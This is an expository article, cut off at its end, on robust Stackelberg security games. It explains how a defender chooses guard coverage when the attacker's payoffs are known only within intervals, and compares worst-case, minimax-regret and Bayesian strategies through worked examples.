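# Robust Stackelberg security games: choosing a defence when the attacker's payoffs are known only within bounds

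## The problem: committing to a defence against an attacker whose aims are unknown

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has too few guards to protect every target and an attacker who studies how the defender uses them before choosing where to strike. The targets might be airport terminals, passenger flights, berths in a port or computer servers. The defender moves first and may act at random. For example, the police can use a weighted lottery each morning to choose which terminal to guard, instead of guarding the same one every day. An attacker who watches for long enough learns the weights of the lottery but not the result of the next draw.

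Game theorists call any game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who wrote in the 1930s about markets with two competing firms. In a security game, the defender is the leader, who commits first, and the attacker is the follower, who observes and responds. Security agencies in the United States have used such games to plan patrols. But to compute a patrol, the defender has to put a number on how much the attacker wants each target, and nobody has a reliable way to find those numbers. Robust security games are for cases where the defender knows only that each number lies between certain limits.

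### Targets, guards and four payoffs

The standard form of the model comes from *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). The defender has a number of identical guards and a larger number of targets, and the attacker strikes exactly one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if it is attacked with a guard present and one for each side if it is attacked without. A guard always raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's. In the paper's example, the defender gets 5 with a guard present and −20 without, while the attacker gets −10 and 30.

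The attacker's gains need not equal the defender's losses. A terrorist may care about the cost of mounting an attack or the propaganda value of a target, and neither need matter much to the police. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues make this point in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), drawing on earlier work on counter-terrorism. So the defender cannot work out the attacker's payoffs just by reversing the signs of their own.

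The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. What the other guards are doing at that moment makes no difference. This allows a very short description of what the defender does. The *coverage* of a target is the probability that a guard protects it, and a defender strategy is a list of coverages that the available guards can supply: each one lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to no more than the number of guards. If a target has coverage *c*, an attack on it gives each player an expected payoff of

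*c* × (payoff with a guard present) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff with no guard).

With the numbers above, a coverage of 0.5 gives the attacker an expected payoff of 10 and the defender −7.5. At a coverage of 0.75, the attacker's expected payoff from striking that target is zero.

Ten guards can stand at a hundred targets in about 17 trillion different ways, whereas a list of coverages for the same problem has only a hundred entries. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues showed that a lottery over actual postings can produce any such list if the guards are interchangeable and can go anywhere. But air marshals are restricted to tours that bring them home. If a lone marshal can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, no lottery will cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering flight 2.

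The attacker looks at the coverages, works out the expected payoff from every target and strikes where it is highest. This choice is the attacker's *best response*. To make it, the attacker needs to know only the coverages, and can learn them by watching. The defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to predict the response, but cannot learn anything about them by watching until an attack comes.

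### Why the defender gains by committing, and by committing to a lottery

A player can benefit from letting the opponent see their plan. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how with a small game that is not about security. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
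| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays U, which gives a higher payoff than D whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays L, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to D and the follower sees this, the follower prefers R and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to a lottery that plays U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51. The follower still prefers R (0.51 against 0.49), and the leader gets 2.49 on average. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that, in general, a leader who can commit to a lottery does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves.

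In security, the case for the lottery is plainer, because a guard who always stands in the same place shows the attacker which place to avoid. The lottery also needs the right weights. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, point out that giving every target an equal chance of being guarded wastes guards on places few attackers want, and that weighting each target by its value is still not enough, because an intelligent attacker adapts to the weights. A Stackelberg game takes that adaptation into account when setting the weights.

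Jain, Tsai and colleagues describe two systems that put this into practice. ARMOR sets the locations of vehicle checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and the routes of dog patrols inside its terminals. The airport police have used it since August 2007, and by January 2009 officers at its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. IRIS assigns air marshals to flights, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of it in October 2009. A third system, PROTECT, plans the US Coast Guard's port patrols in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, according to Tambe in *Developing the Science and Applications of Security Games*. These deployments show that agencies found the model usable, but not how many attacks it prevented, which is much harder to measure.

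The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker observes the defender's strategy before acting, but surveillance is costly and some guards work undercover. Korzhyk and colleagues studied what happens when a defender prepares for an observant attacker and faces one who has not observed the defence. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the defender loses nothing by the mistake, because every optimal strategy for the Stackelberg game is also an equilibrium strategy when the players move simultaneously. Airport checkpoints meet this condition but air marshals' tours do not, though the two kinds of strategy almost always coincided in the experiments. Being wrong about the attacker's surveillance is therefore a fairly mild problem for this model, and less serious than being wrong about the attacker's payoffs.

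### Solving the game when all the payoffs are known

Suppose for now that the defender knows every payoff exactly, and that the guards are identical and can protect any target. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues developed a method for this case, ORIGAMI, that needs little more than arithmetic. The defender starts with no coverage and ranks the targets by what the attacker would get from attacking each one unprotected. The defender covers the top target until its expected payoff to the attacker falls to that of the second. Coverage of both then rises, keeping the attacker's expected payoffs from them equal, until they fall to that of the third target, and so on. The method stops when the guards run out or some target is certain to be guarded.

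A defender has one guard and three targets, which would give the attacker 12, 6 and 3 if unprotected and 0 if the guard is there. Guarding the first target with probability 0.5 lowers the attacker's expected payoff there to 6, the same as at the second. Lowering both to 3 would take another 0.75 of coverage, but only 0.5 remains, so the defender splits it between them in the ratio 1:2, which keeps their payoffs equal. The final coverages are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The attacker expects 4 from either of the first two targets and 3 from the last, which therefore needs no guard.

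A tie is the best the defender can do. Adding coverage to a target the attacker already finds unattractive does not change the attacker's choice. Moving coverage from one tied target to another draws the attacker to a target that lost coverage, where the defender does worse than under the tie. This argument assumes that an attacker facing a tie picks the target that is best for the defender, which causes a good deal of trouble.

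In the basic model, as long as a guard is better than no guard, the coverages depend only on the attacker's payoffs, which the defender is least able to check. The defender's own payoffs determine only how much the strategy is worth. When guards must follow schedules, the defender has to solve an optimisation problem that includes both sets of payoffs.

### Favourable tie-breaking

*Favourable tie-breaking* is the assumption that an indifferent attacker picks the target best for the defender. Game theorists call the resulting solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the solution under the opposite assumption a weak one. Favourable tie-breaking is a strange assumption to make about an enemy, and the main reason for it is technical, since without it there may be no best strategy. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's game, the leader gets 2.49 by playing U with probability 0.49 and 2.499 with probability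 0.499, approaching 2.5 as the probability approaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the follower is indifferent. If the follower then plays R, the leader gets 2.5, and this strategy is optimal. If the follower plays L, the leader gets only 0.5, and no strategy is best because any probability below 0.5 can be improved by moving slightly closer to 0.5. In *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), where players dislike risk, an equilibrium also always exists with favourable tie-breaking but may not exist with unfavourable tie-breaking.

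The usual justification for the assumption about ties is that it is harmless. The defender can move a small amount of coverage away from the target it would rather see attacked, so that the attacker strictly prefers to strike there, and lose almost nothing. Korzhyk and colleagues make this argument in a footnote, adding that the assumption serves only to make the optimal solution well defined. Ties are also common here, since the method above creates them on purpose.

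*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small change of strategy cannot always induce the attacker to break a tie in the defender's favour. Its example has four targets, one guard and four permitted schedules, each covering a fixed set of targets. If ties are broken in the defender's favour, the attacker strikes the second target and the defender's optimal strategy yields −1/3. But because the schedules link the coverage of different targets, every small change to that strategy sends the attacker elsewhere, and the best the defender can reach this way is close to −2/3. A quite different strategy gets arbitrarily close to −1/2, so the strategy that is optimal under favourable tie-breaking is the wrong one to use. An agency that relied on the −1/3 figure to decide how many guards to hire would also hire too few.

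*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that the trouble extends beyond awkward schedules. An optimal commitment is *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which either involves no randomising or is unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random as well, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unstable exactly when it is randomised.

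In their two-by-two example, the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's choice of row and 0 otherwise. The follower therefore picks the first column when the leader's probability of playing the first row is above one half, picks the second column when it is below, and is indifferent at one half. On either side of that point, the leader's expected payoff is a straight line, so it is highest either at an end, where the leader doesn't randomise, or at the point of indifference. There, the leader gets the same expected payoff whichever column the follower picks only if the two columns of the leader's payoffs have the same sum, which has probability zero when the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

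This is in tension with the usual argument for assuming that ties break in the leader's favour, but does not contradict it. Von Stengel and Zamir had shown that in almost all games the leader can get as close as desired to the optimistic payoff, even when ties go against the leader, by committing to a strategy very close to the optimal one. Bulinski and colleagues accept this, but object that a follower who gives up a tiny amount, perhaps by mistake, can then cost the leader a great deal.

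The theorem does not directly cover security games, because it concerns tables in which every entry varies freely, while in a security game the payoff at an unprotected target is the same wherever the guards are. I still expect it to carry over, because here too attacks on two targets that tie for the attacker will hurt the defender equally only by coincidence. The exception that Bulinski and colleagues name is the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so whenever the attacker is indifferent the defender is too.

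### One guard, two targets and a reasonable guess

The smallest example of the problem has one guard and two targets, A and B. The guard protects A with probability *x* and B with probability 1 − *x*. If the attacker strikes the guarded target, neither side gains or loses anything. If the attacker strikes the unguarded target, the defender loses 10 at A or 5 at B, and the attacker gains *r*A at A or *r*B at B. The defender knows only that *r*A and *r*B each lie between 2 and 8.

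Target A is unprotected with probability 1 − *x*, so striking it gives the attacker an expected (1 − *x*)*r*A. Target B is unprotected with probability *x*, so striking it gives *x r*B. The attacker is indifferent when the two are equal, which happens at

*x* = *r*A / (*r*A + *r*B).

This is 0.2 if *r*A = 2 and *r*B = 8, and 0.8 if *r*A = 8 and *r*B = 2. Any value in between is also possible, so the bounds on the attacker's rewards leave the defender with candidate strategies ranging from guarding B most of the time to guarding A most of the time.

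| Attacker's rewards at A and B | Tie at *x* = | Defender's payoff if the attacker strikes A | Defender's payoff if the attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.2 | −8 | −1 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.8 | −2 | −4 |

A sensible analyst who needed a single number for each reward would probably take the midpoint of its range, which is 5 in both cases. The *point-estimate strategy* is the one that is optimal if the attacker's payoffs equal a single best guess, and here it is *x* = 0.5. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, it strikes B, and the defender's predicted payoff is −2.5. No other strategy does better if the guess is right, because with more coverage at A the attacker still strikes B, which is now more exposed, and with less it switches to A and the defender loses more than 5.

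Now let the true rewards be 5.1 at A and 5 at B. The guess was off by two per cent at one target and exactly right at the other. Facing *x* = 0.5, the attacker expects 2.55 from A and 2.50 from B, and strikes A. The defender's payoff is −5, twice the promised loss. A defender who had known the true rewards would have chosen *x* ≈ 0.505 and got about −2.52. (The shortfall between what a strategy delivers and what the best strategy for the true payoffs would have delivered is called regret.)

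The usual argument for favourable tie-breaking, that the defender can settle the tie with a small change in coverage, helps only a little here. Suppose the defender raises the coverage of A to 0.51. An attacker with rewards of 5 and 5 now strictly prefers B, and the defender gets −2.55, a negligible sacrifice. But the attacker strikes B only as long as *r*A is less than 0.51/0.49 times *r*B, or about 1.04 times. An adjustment designed to settle a tie between known payoffs protects only against errors of about its own size, and the bounds allow *r*A to be as much as four times *r*B. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) similarly object in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* that the arguments for favourable tie-breaking depend on an attacker who maximises precisely.

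Some errors do no harm. If the attacker in fact prefers B, the attack falls on B and the defender gets the predicted −2.5. The harmful errors are those where the attacker in fact prefers A, because the defender has more to lose there. The attacker's tie leaves the defender indifferent too only when *r*A is exactly twice *r*B, which puts the tie at *x* = 2/3 and makes the attacker's rewards proportional to the defender's losses. This is the zero-sum exception again, up to a change of scale.

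It is tempting to go further and say that the point-estimate strategy fails half the time, since *r*A exceeds *r*B in half of all the pairs that the bounds allow. But this treats every pair as equally likely, and the defender has no grounds for that. Attackers might nearly all prefer A, for the same reasons that make its loss costly to the defender. The bounds say which rewards are possible, and at *x* = 0.5 the possible rewards include some that send the attacker to A and some that send the attacker to B. (The targets that could be the attacker's best choice for some payoffs within the bounds form what Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich call the potential attack set.)

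### Probabilities or bounds

The established way to handle this kind of uncertainty is with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the attacker's possible payoffs. A Stackelberg game with a prior added is called a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender treats the attacker as one of several types, each with its own payoffs and probability, and each type sees the coverages and makes its own best response. The Bayesian strategy is the set of coverages that gives the defender the highest expected payoff over the types. If the attacker in the two-target example had rewards of 8 and 2 or of 2 and 8 with equal probability, the Bayesian strategy would be *x* = 0.8. The defender would lose 2 against the type that values A more and 4 against the type that values B more, for an expected payoff of −3. This again assumes favourable tie-breaking, since the type that values A more is indifferent at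 0.8. ARMOR and IRIS both use games of this form.

The method is sound if the prior is, but a sound prior is hard to obtain. Attacks on airports are rare, attackers cannot be surveyed, and a defender who cannot say whether a terrorist values a terminal at 3 or at 7 is unlikely to know the probability of each. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich note that the models behind deployed systems draw on expert judgement, and that experts may be confident that one target attracts attackers more than another without being able to give either an exact value.

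Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich instead use *payoff intervals*, each of which gives a lower and an upper bound on one of the attacker's payoffs, with no information about which values in between are likelier. An interval does not imply a uniform distribution, which would make a reward between 2 and 5, for instance, exactly as probable as one between 5 and 8. The literature calls methods that use such bounds robust, or distribution-free. The three researchers argue that experts find intervals easier to supply and understand than distributions, and that the resulting games are easier to solve. Without a distribution, however, the defender has no expected payoff to maximise and needs another criterion for the best strategy. The researchers have the defender choose the coverages that maximise the worst-case payoff over all attacker payoffs within the intervals.

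## Setting bounds on the attacker's payoffs

A defender who puts an interval of 2 to 8 on the attacker's reward at target A assumes that the reward is a fixed number in that range and that the attacker knows it. If the defender learned that the reward at A was 8, the interval for target B would not change.

A payoff interval describes the defender's ignorance of the attacker's preferences, and it bounds only what an attack is worth to the attacker on average. The outcome of an attack can also depend on chance. A bomber may not know how many people will be nearby when the bomb goes off, and that uncertainty would remain even if the defender knew everything the bomber knew. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* deals with payoffs of this kind, which stay random until after both players have chosen.

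### From robust optimisation to security games

In the late 1960s John Harsanyi introduced games in which players hold a prior, a probability distribution over what they don't know. Robust optimisation does without a prior. A planner specifies the set of values that an unknown quantity could take and picks the plan with the best worst-case result over that set. In 2006 Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas applied this method to games and called the result robust game theory. Each player knows only that the payoffs belong to some set, and prepares for the worst case.

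In a security game, only the defender has to set bounds on the opponent's payoffs, because the attacker can see the coverages. Kiekintveld and Kreinovich (2011) set out a simple interval model in *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, which Kiekintveld and colleagues extended in 2013. In risk analysis, *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information* (2012) also used intervals for an attacker's valuations of targets. Its abstract mentions no earlier use of such intervals in homeland security, so the two lines of work probably began separately. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extended the approach to games with several moves.

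### How a defender arrives at the numbers

Most intervals for counter-terrorism have to come from expert judgement. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, explain that defenders typically hire risk analysts to judge how an attack on each target would affect lives, property and economic activity. Experts are commonly asked for a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound, a method that *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* calls the three-step format. The bounds are usually percentiles of what the expert believes, so that the expert is, for example, 90% sure the true value lies between them.

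The security game is solved as if the attacker's rewards were certain to lie within the analyst's ranges, so a robust strategy's guarantee holds only if every range is right. With ten targets, if the analyst is rightly 90% sure of each range and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

Analysts are also likely to be less reliable than they think. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 quantities, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so that each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Experts centred their intervals closer to the truth but also made them narrower,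 so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts did better than laypeople but were still overconfident. Participants gave 75% intervals for four outcomes, of which a well-calibrated person's intervals should contain three. The median expert's intervals contained two and the median layperson's contained none. Friedman (2025) notes that political psychologists often accuse national security officials of overconfidence.

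Terrorism analysts have a further handicap: they never find out the attacker's true payoffs, so they cannot learn from their mistakes. The questions put to experts can be designed to reduce overconfidence. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy experts for 80% intervals because people tend to be less overconfident about those, and *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) studied the effect of the question format. A cruder remedy is to widen the interval afterwards. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a stated 90% interval that contains the truth only half the time must be made about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. An expert's range of 4 to 6 would become roughly 2.6 to 7.4.

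Some defenders can estimate the attacker's payoffs from data. *Making the most of Our Regrets*, by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, uses a year of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 40,611 observations of animals, poachers and snares. It divides the park into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre and takes the density of animals in each cell as the poacher's reward, after smoothing the counts to allow for animals wandering between cells. But rangers may patrol only a small part of a park, and animals migrate between seasons, so for many cells the defender still has only a range. A count of animals is also an imperfect measure of what poachers want. Including the distance to each cell from the nearest entry point improved the paper's predictions of where attacks happened in 2012.

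A defender who has a probability distribution for a payoff can reduce it to an interval, because interval games are much faster to solve. Kiekintveld and colleagues do this by taking the mean and going a fixed number of standard deviations either side of it. A reward with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gives an interval of 2 to 8 if the multiplier is 2, and 3.5 to 6.5 if it is 1. The researchers tried eight multipliers from 0.6 to 2.0 and kept whichever worked best in each setting. The best multiplier tended to be smaller when there were fewer targets or more uncertainty. The true payoff can fall outside an interval made this way, and with a normal distribution, a multiplier of 0.6 leaves out more than half of the probability.

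### Which payoffs are uncertain

Kiekintveld and Kreinovich gave intervals only to the attacker's reward for a successful attack. An attack on a guarded target was worth zero to both sides, as it is in the two-target example. The 2013 model adds an interval for the attacker's penalty, the payoff from striking a guarded target. At a target with coverage *c*, the attacker's expected payoff then lies between

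(1 − *c*) × (lowest reward) + *c* × (lowest penalty)

and the same expression with the highest values. Take a target with a reward between 2 and 3 and a penalty between −2 and 0. Left unguarded, it is worth 2 to 3 to the attacker. At a coverage of 0.5 it is worth 0 to 1.5, and with a guard always there, −2 to 0. So uncertainty about rewards matters most at lightly guarded targets, and uncertainty about penalties at heavily guarded ones.

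Both models assume that the defender knows their own payoffs. Kiekintveld and Kreinovich justify this by arguing that defenders know their own preferences better than the attacker's, which is reasonable for an airport. But in a wildlife park, the number of animals in a cell determines both what the poacher gains and what the park loses, and the defender is unsure of both. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues deal with this by assuming a zero-sum game, so one interval covers both players' payoffs.

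If the defender's payoffs are not tied to the attacker's in this way, a defender preparing for the worst can assume the largest possible loss at every target, since the attacker's choice does not depend on the defender's losses. For example, if the loss at A in the two-target example were anywhere between 8 and 12, instead of a known 10, the defender would plan for 12. In a zero-sum game, preparing for the worst is even easier, because the attacker always strikes where the defender loses most. The defender can set every attacker payoff at the top of its interval and solve the game as if all the payoffs were known.

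### Independent bounds and linked bounds

When each payoff has its own interval, the payoffs can take any combination of values within those intervals. To check whether the attacker could want to strike a given target, Kiekintveld and colleagues give that target its highest payoffs and every other target its lowest. Checking A in the two-target example with *x* = 0.7 means setting the reward to 8 at A and 2 at B. Striking A is then worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and striking B 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so A belongs to the potential attack set.

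That combination may be far-fetched even if each value is possible by itself. An attacker who wants casualties will value every crowded terminal highly, and one who wants to cause economic damage may value none of them, so the rewards at crowded terminals ought to rise and fall together. A budget of uncertainty can limit far-fetched combinations by capping how many of the unknown values are at their worst at the same time. The 2012 paper on defensive budgets borrows this idea from robust optimisation.

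Another way is to bound the attacker's payoffs relative to one another. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes which target is best for the attacker. Rewards of 2 and 8 lead to the same attack as rewards of 20 and 80. So in the two-target example, only the ratio *r*A/*r*B matters, and the attacker is indifferent at *x* = ratio / (1 + ratio). Independent intervals of 2 to 8 let the ratio be anything from 2/8 = 0.25 to 8/2 = 4. An expert might be able to narrow that range.

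| What the defender knows | Ratio *r*A/*r*B | Attacker could strike either target when *x* is |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward is between 2 and 8 | 0.25 to 4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Neither reward is more than twice the other | 0.5 to 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Rewards as in the first row, and A is worth at least as much as B | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Rewards as in the first row, and B is worth at least as much as A | 0.25 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

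An expert can say that one target is worth at most twice as much as another without choosing a scale, but "between 2 and 8" means nothing until someone decides what 1 stands for. With two targets, the defender can put bounds on the ratio into the existing model by fixing the reward at B at 1 and giving A an interval of 0.5 to 2. This works less well with a third target, C. If C has the same interval as A, the model lets A be worth anything from a quarter of C to four times C, even if the expert would call those extremes absurd. Ruling them out requires a constraint that links the payoffs directly, which the interval models described here don't allow.

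### Arguments for and against intervals

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues agree with Kiekintveld and colleagues that specifying a prior is often too much to ask of experts on terrorism, and the burden grows with the number of targets. For ten targets with uncertain rewards, an interval model needs twenty numbers, two for each target. A prior needs a distribution for each reward and, unless the rewards are independent, a description of how they depend on one another. An expert pressed for all of this will supply it, and the result will look more precise than the expert's knowledge. A single best guess is also fragile in games with several defenders. According to Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, slight errors about the attacker's utility can change the defenders' payoffs dramatically.

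But an interval is also falsely precise. A range of 2 to 8 allows a reward of 7.9 but rules out one of 8.1, a distinction no expert believes. The exact endpoints matter because a defender who prepares for the worst is preparing for payoffs at the ends of the intervals. The midpoint, which experts judge comparatively well, affects the defence only through the endpoints.

Intervals also discard what experts know about likelihood. An analyst may be nearly certain that the attacker prefers B, yet the defender will still plan for an attacker who values A four times as much. Some researchers think probabilities are easier to obtain than advocates of intervals suggest. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues propose breaking a forecast of an adversary's actions into several simpler assessments and combining them with a model of how the adversary reasons. *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using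 Ordinal Judgments* asks experts only to order the targets by attractiveness, and derives probability distributions from their orderings mathematically. An ordering is arguably easier to give than an interval. But the distributions also depend on the modeller's assumptions, particularly about how the adversary's utility divides into separate attributes, so some of the guesswork shifts from the expert to the modeller.

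### Bounds that are too wide

If the intervals are wide enough, the attacker could strike any target, and a defender who prepares for the worst ends up ignoring the attacker's payoffs. This happens in the two-target example. For any *x* between 0.2 and 0.8, the attacker could strike either target, so the defender's best guarantee within this range comes from making the two losses equal. Setting 10(1 − *x*) = 5*x* gives *x* = 2/3 and a loss of 3.33. Values of *x* outside the range rule out one target, but the defender then loses at least 4 at the other. Replacing the bounds 2 and 8 with 1 and 100 would lead to the same coverage.

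The attacker's payoffs matter only when the defender can rule out an attacker who values A at least twice as much as B. Intervals centred on 5 must therefore be narrower than about 3.3 to 6.7. With intervals of 4 to 6, a coverage just above 0.6 makes A the worse choice even for an attacker with rewards of 6 at A and 4 at B, and the guaranteed loss falls to about 3. Of the extra facts in the table, only the last, that B is worth at least as much to the attacker as A, improves the guarantee, lowering the loss to 2.5 at *x* = 0.5. Knowing that neither reward is more than twice the other rules out many possible attackers but does not improve the guarantee.

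Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues give a starker example, with one guard and three targets. At every target the attacker's reward is between 0 and 10 and the penalty between −4 and 0. The rewards and penalties could all be zero, so even a permanently guarded target might be as attractive as any other, and no strategy removes any target from the potential attack set. A guard raises the defender's payoff from an attack on the first target from −7 to −6, and on the second from −6 to 5. A defender who prepares for the worst case keeps the guard permanently at the first target, where it does the least good, because that is the only way to avoid a −7. The researchers use this example to argue for minimising regret instead.

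Simulations also show this drift towards ignoring the attacker. Kiekintveld and colleagues solved 200 random games repeatedly with wider and wider intervals. The robust strategies did slightly worse against an attacker whose payoffs were known exactly. As the intervals widened, they did increasingly well against an attacker who disregards their own payoffs and always attacks the target that would hurt the defender most. Such a strategy can still be useful, but the defender could have computed it without consulting an expert. An easy check is to move the attacker's intervals and solve again. If the coverages stay the same, the intervals are not affecting the defence.

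### Bounds that are too narrow

If the true payoffs lie outside the intervals, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the defender in the two-target example trusts an expert's range of 4 to 6 for both rewards and sets *x* = 0.61. If that range is correct, the attacker will strike B and the defender will lose 3.05. But if the true rewards are 7 at A and 4 at B, A is worth 0.39 × 7 = 2.73 to the attacker and B is worth 0.61 × 4 = 2.44. The attacker strikes A and the defender loses 3.9, which is more than the 3.33 that the defender could have guaranteed without any information about the attacker.

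A true reward outside its interval does not always harm the defender. If the true rewards are 4 at A and 7 at B, the reward at B is outside its interval, but the attacker still chooses B, as the defender expected. Only the upper bound at A and the lower bound at B matter, so an expert's time is best spent on those.

Correcting for overconfidence can replace one failure with the other. If the expert's 4 to 6 is really a 50% interval, the corrected interval is 2.6 to 7.4. A could then be worth almost three times as much as B, which puts the defender back at *x* = 2/3. If the expert's knowledge is that poor, no choice of width avoids both problems, though better information might.

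Intervals that are too narrow are also harder to detect, because the calculation runs normally and returns a better guarantee than it should. The clearest warning is an attack on a target outside the potential attack set, since the intervals imply that this cannot happen. The Ugandan park recorded 2,352 attacks in 2012, enough for a bad interval to show up quickly. An airport might go decades without an attack. Even when one came, an attack on a target inside the set would not prove the intervals right.

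## Choosing what to optimise: the worst case, the regret or the expected payoff

The defender still has to choose one list of coverages, and the bounds alone rule out very few. In the two-target example (one guard, attacker rewards between 2 and 8 at each target, defender losses of 10 at A and 5 at B), a coverage of 0.9 at A always sends the attacker to B, for an expected loss of 4.5. With a coverage of 0.8, the expected loss is never more than 4. The coverage of 0.8 therefore *dominates* 0.9, and Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree a sensible choice should respect dominance. But every coverage from 0.2 to 0.8 is undominated, because each is the single best choice against some attacker within the bounds, so the defender needs a further criterion to choose among them.

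### Three criteria

Let *v*(*x*, *u*) be the defender's expected payoff when the coverages are *x* and an attacker with payoffs *u* makes the best response. Let *U* be the set of all attacker payoffs within the intervals.

The *maximin strategy* is the *x* that maximises the defender's worst payoff:

min over *u* in *U* of *v*(*x*, *u*).

The *Bayesian strategy* maximises the expected payoff under a prior *p*:

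sum over *u* of *p*(*u*) × *v*(*x*, *u*).

The other criterion needs a benchmark. Let *V*(*u*) be the highest payoff that any available strategy earns against an attacker with payoffs *u*. This is what the defender would get by knowing *u* and committing accordingly. The *regret* of *x* against *u* is the shortfall,

*R*(*x*, *u*) = *V*(*u*) − *v*(*x*, *u*),

and the *minimax-regret strategy* is the *x* that minimises the largest regret, max over *u* in *U* of *R*(*x*, *u*).

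The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, and Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues brought it to security games in 2014. Manski uses the same three criteria for public policy and notes that people sometimes confuse the worst-case and regret criteria, neither of which uses probabilities, although the two agree only in special cases. Savage describes one such case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954). If the best achievable payoff is zero whatever the truth turns out to be, regret equals the size of the loss, so minimising the largest regret is the same as minimising the largest loss.

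### The two-target example by hand

The maximin strategy is the coverage of 2/3 already found, which limits the expected loss to 3.33.

The regret for each attacker is measured against the loss of a defender who knew that attacker's rewards. Let *t*, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8, be the coverage of A that leaves the attacker indifferent. The informed defender would set *x* = *t* and, with favourable tie-breaking, lose the smaller of 5*t* and 10(1 − *t*). That loss is 1 at *t* = 0.2, rises to 3.33 at *t* = 2/3 and falls to 2 at *t* = 0.8. Attackers with extreme preferences are therefore the easiest to defend against when their rewards are known, and they produce the largest regrets.

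Suppose the defender has chosen *x* and the attacker strikes A. The defender's payoff is −10(1 − *x*). Of all the attackers who would strike A, the one that an informed defender could handle best has rewards of 8 and 2, and the payoff against that attacker would have been −2. The largest regret is therefore

−2 + 10(1 − *x*) = 8 − 10*x*.

If the attacker strikes B instead, the defender's payoff is −5*x*. The most regrettable case is now an attacker with rewards of 2 and 8, against whom an informed defender would have got −1. The largest regret is

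−1 + 5*x* = 5*x* − 1.

The first formula holds for *x* between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4 the regret is larger still. Increasing *x* lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting 8 − 10*x* = 5*x* − 1 gives *x* = 0.6 and a maximum regret of 2.

The table also includes the point-estimate strategy and the Bayesian strategy for the earlier prior, under which rewards of 8 and 2 are as likely as 2 and 8.

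| Strategy | Coverage of A | Payoff if the attacker strikes A | Payoff if the attacker strikes B | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.5 | −5 | −2.5 | −5 | 3 |
| Minimax regret | 0.6 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Maximin | 0.667 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 | 2.33 |
| Bayesian | 0.8 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 3 |

The point-estimate strategy is the worst of the four for a cautious defender, and it comes from assuming the most ordinary-looking attacker.

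Minimax regret tends to even out the regrets. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies it to a defender who randomises over cryptographic algorithms without knowing whether the attacker's budget is 11, 15 or 20. The resulting strategy spreads its probability over four algorithms, with regrets of 3.275, 3.275 and 3.219 for the three budgets.

### What a regret guarantee promises

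A maximum regret of 2 at *x* = 0.6 means that, for every attacker within the bounds, the defender's payoff is at most 2 below what full knowledge of the attacker's payoffs would have earned:

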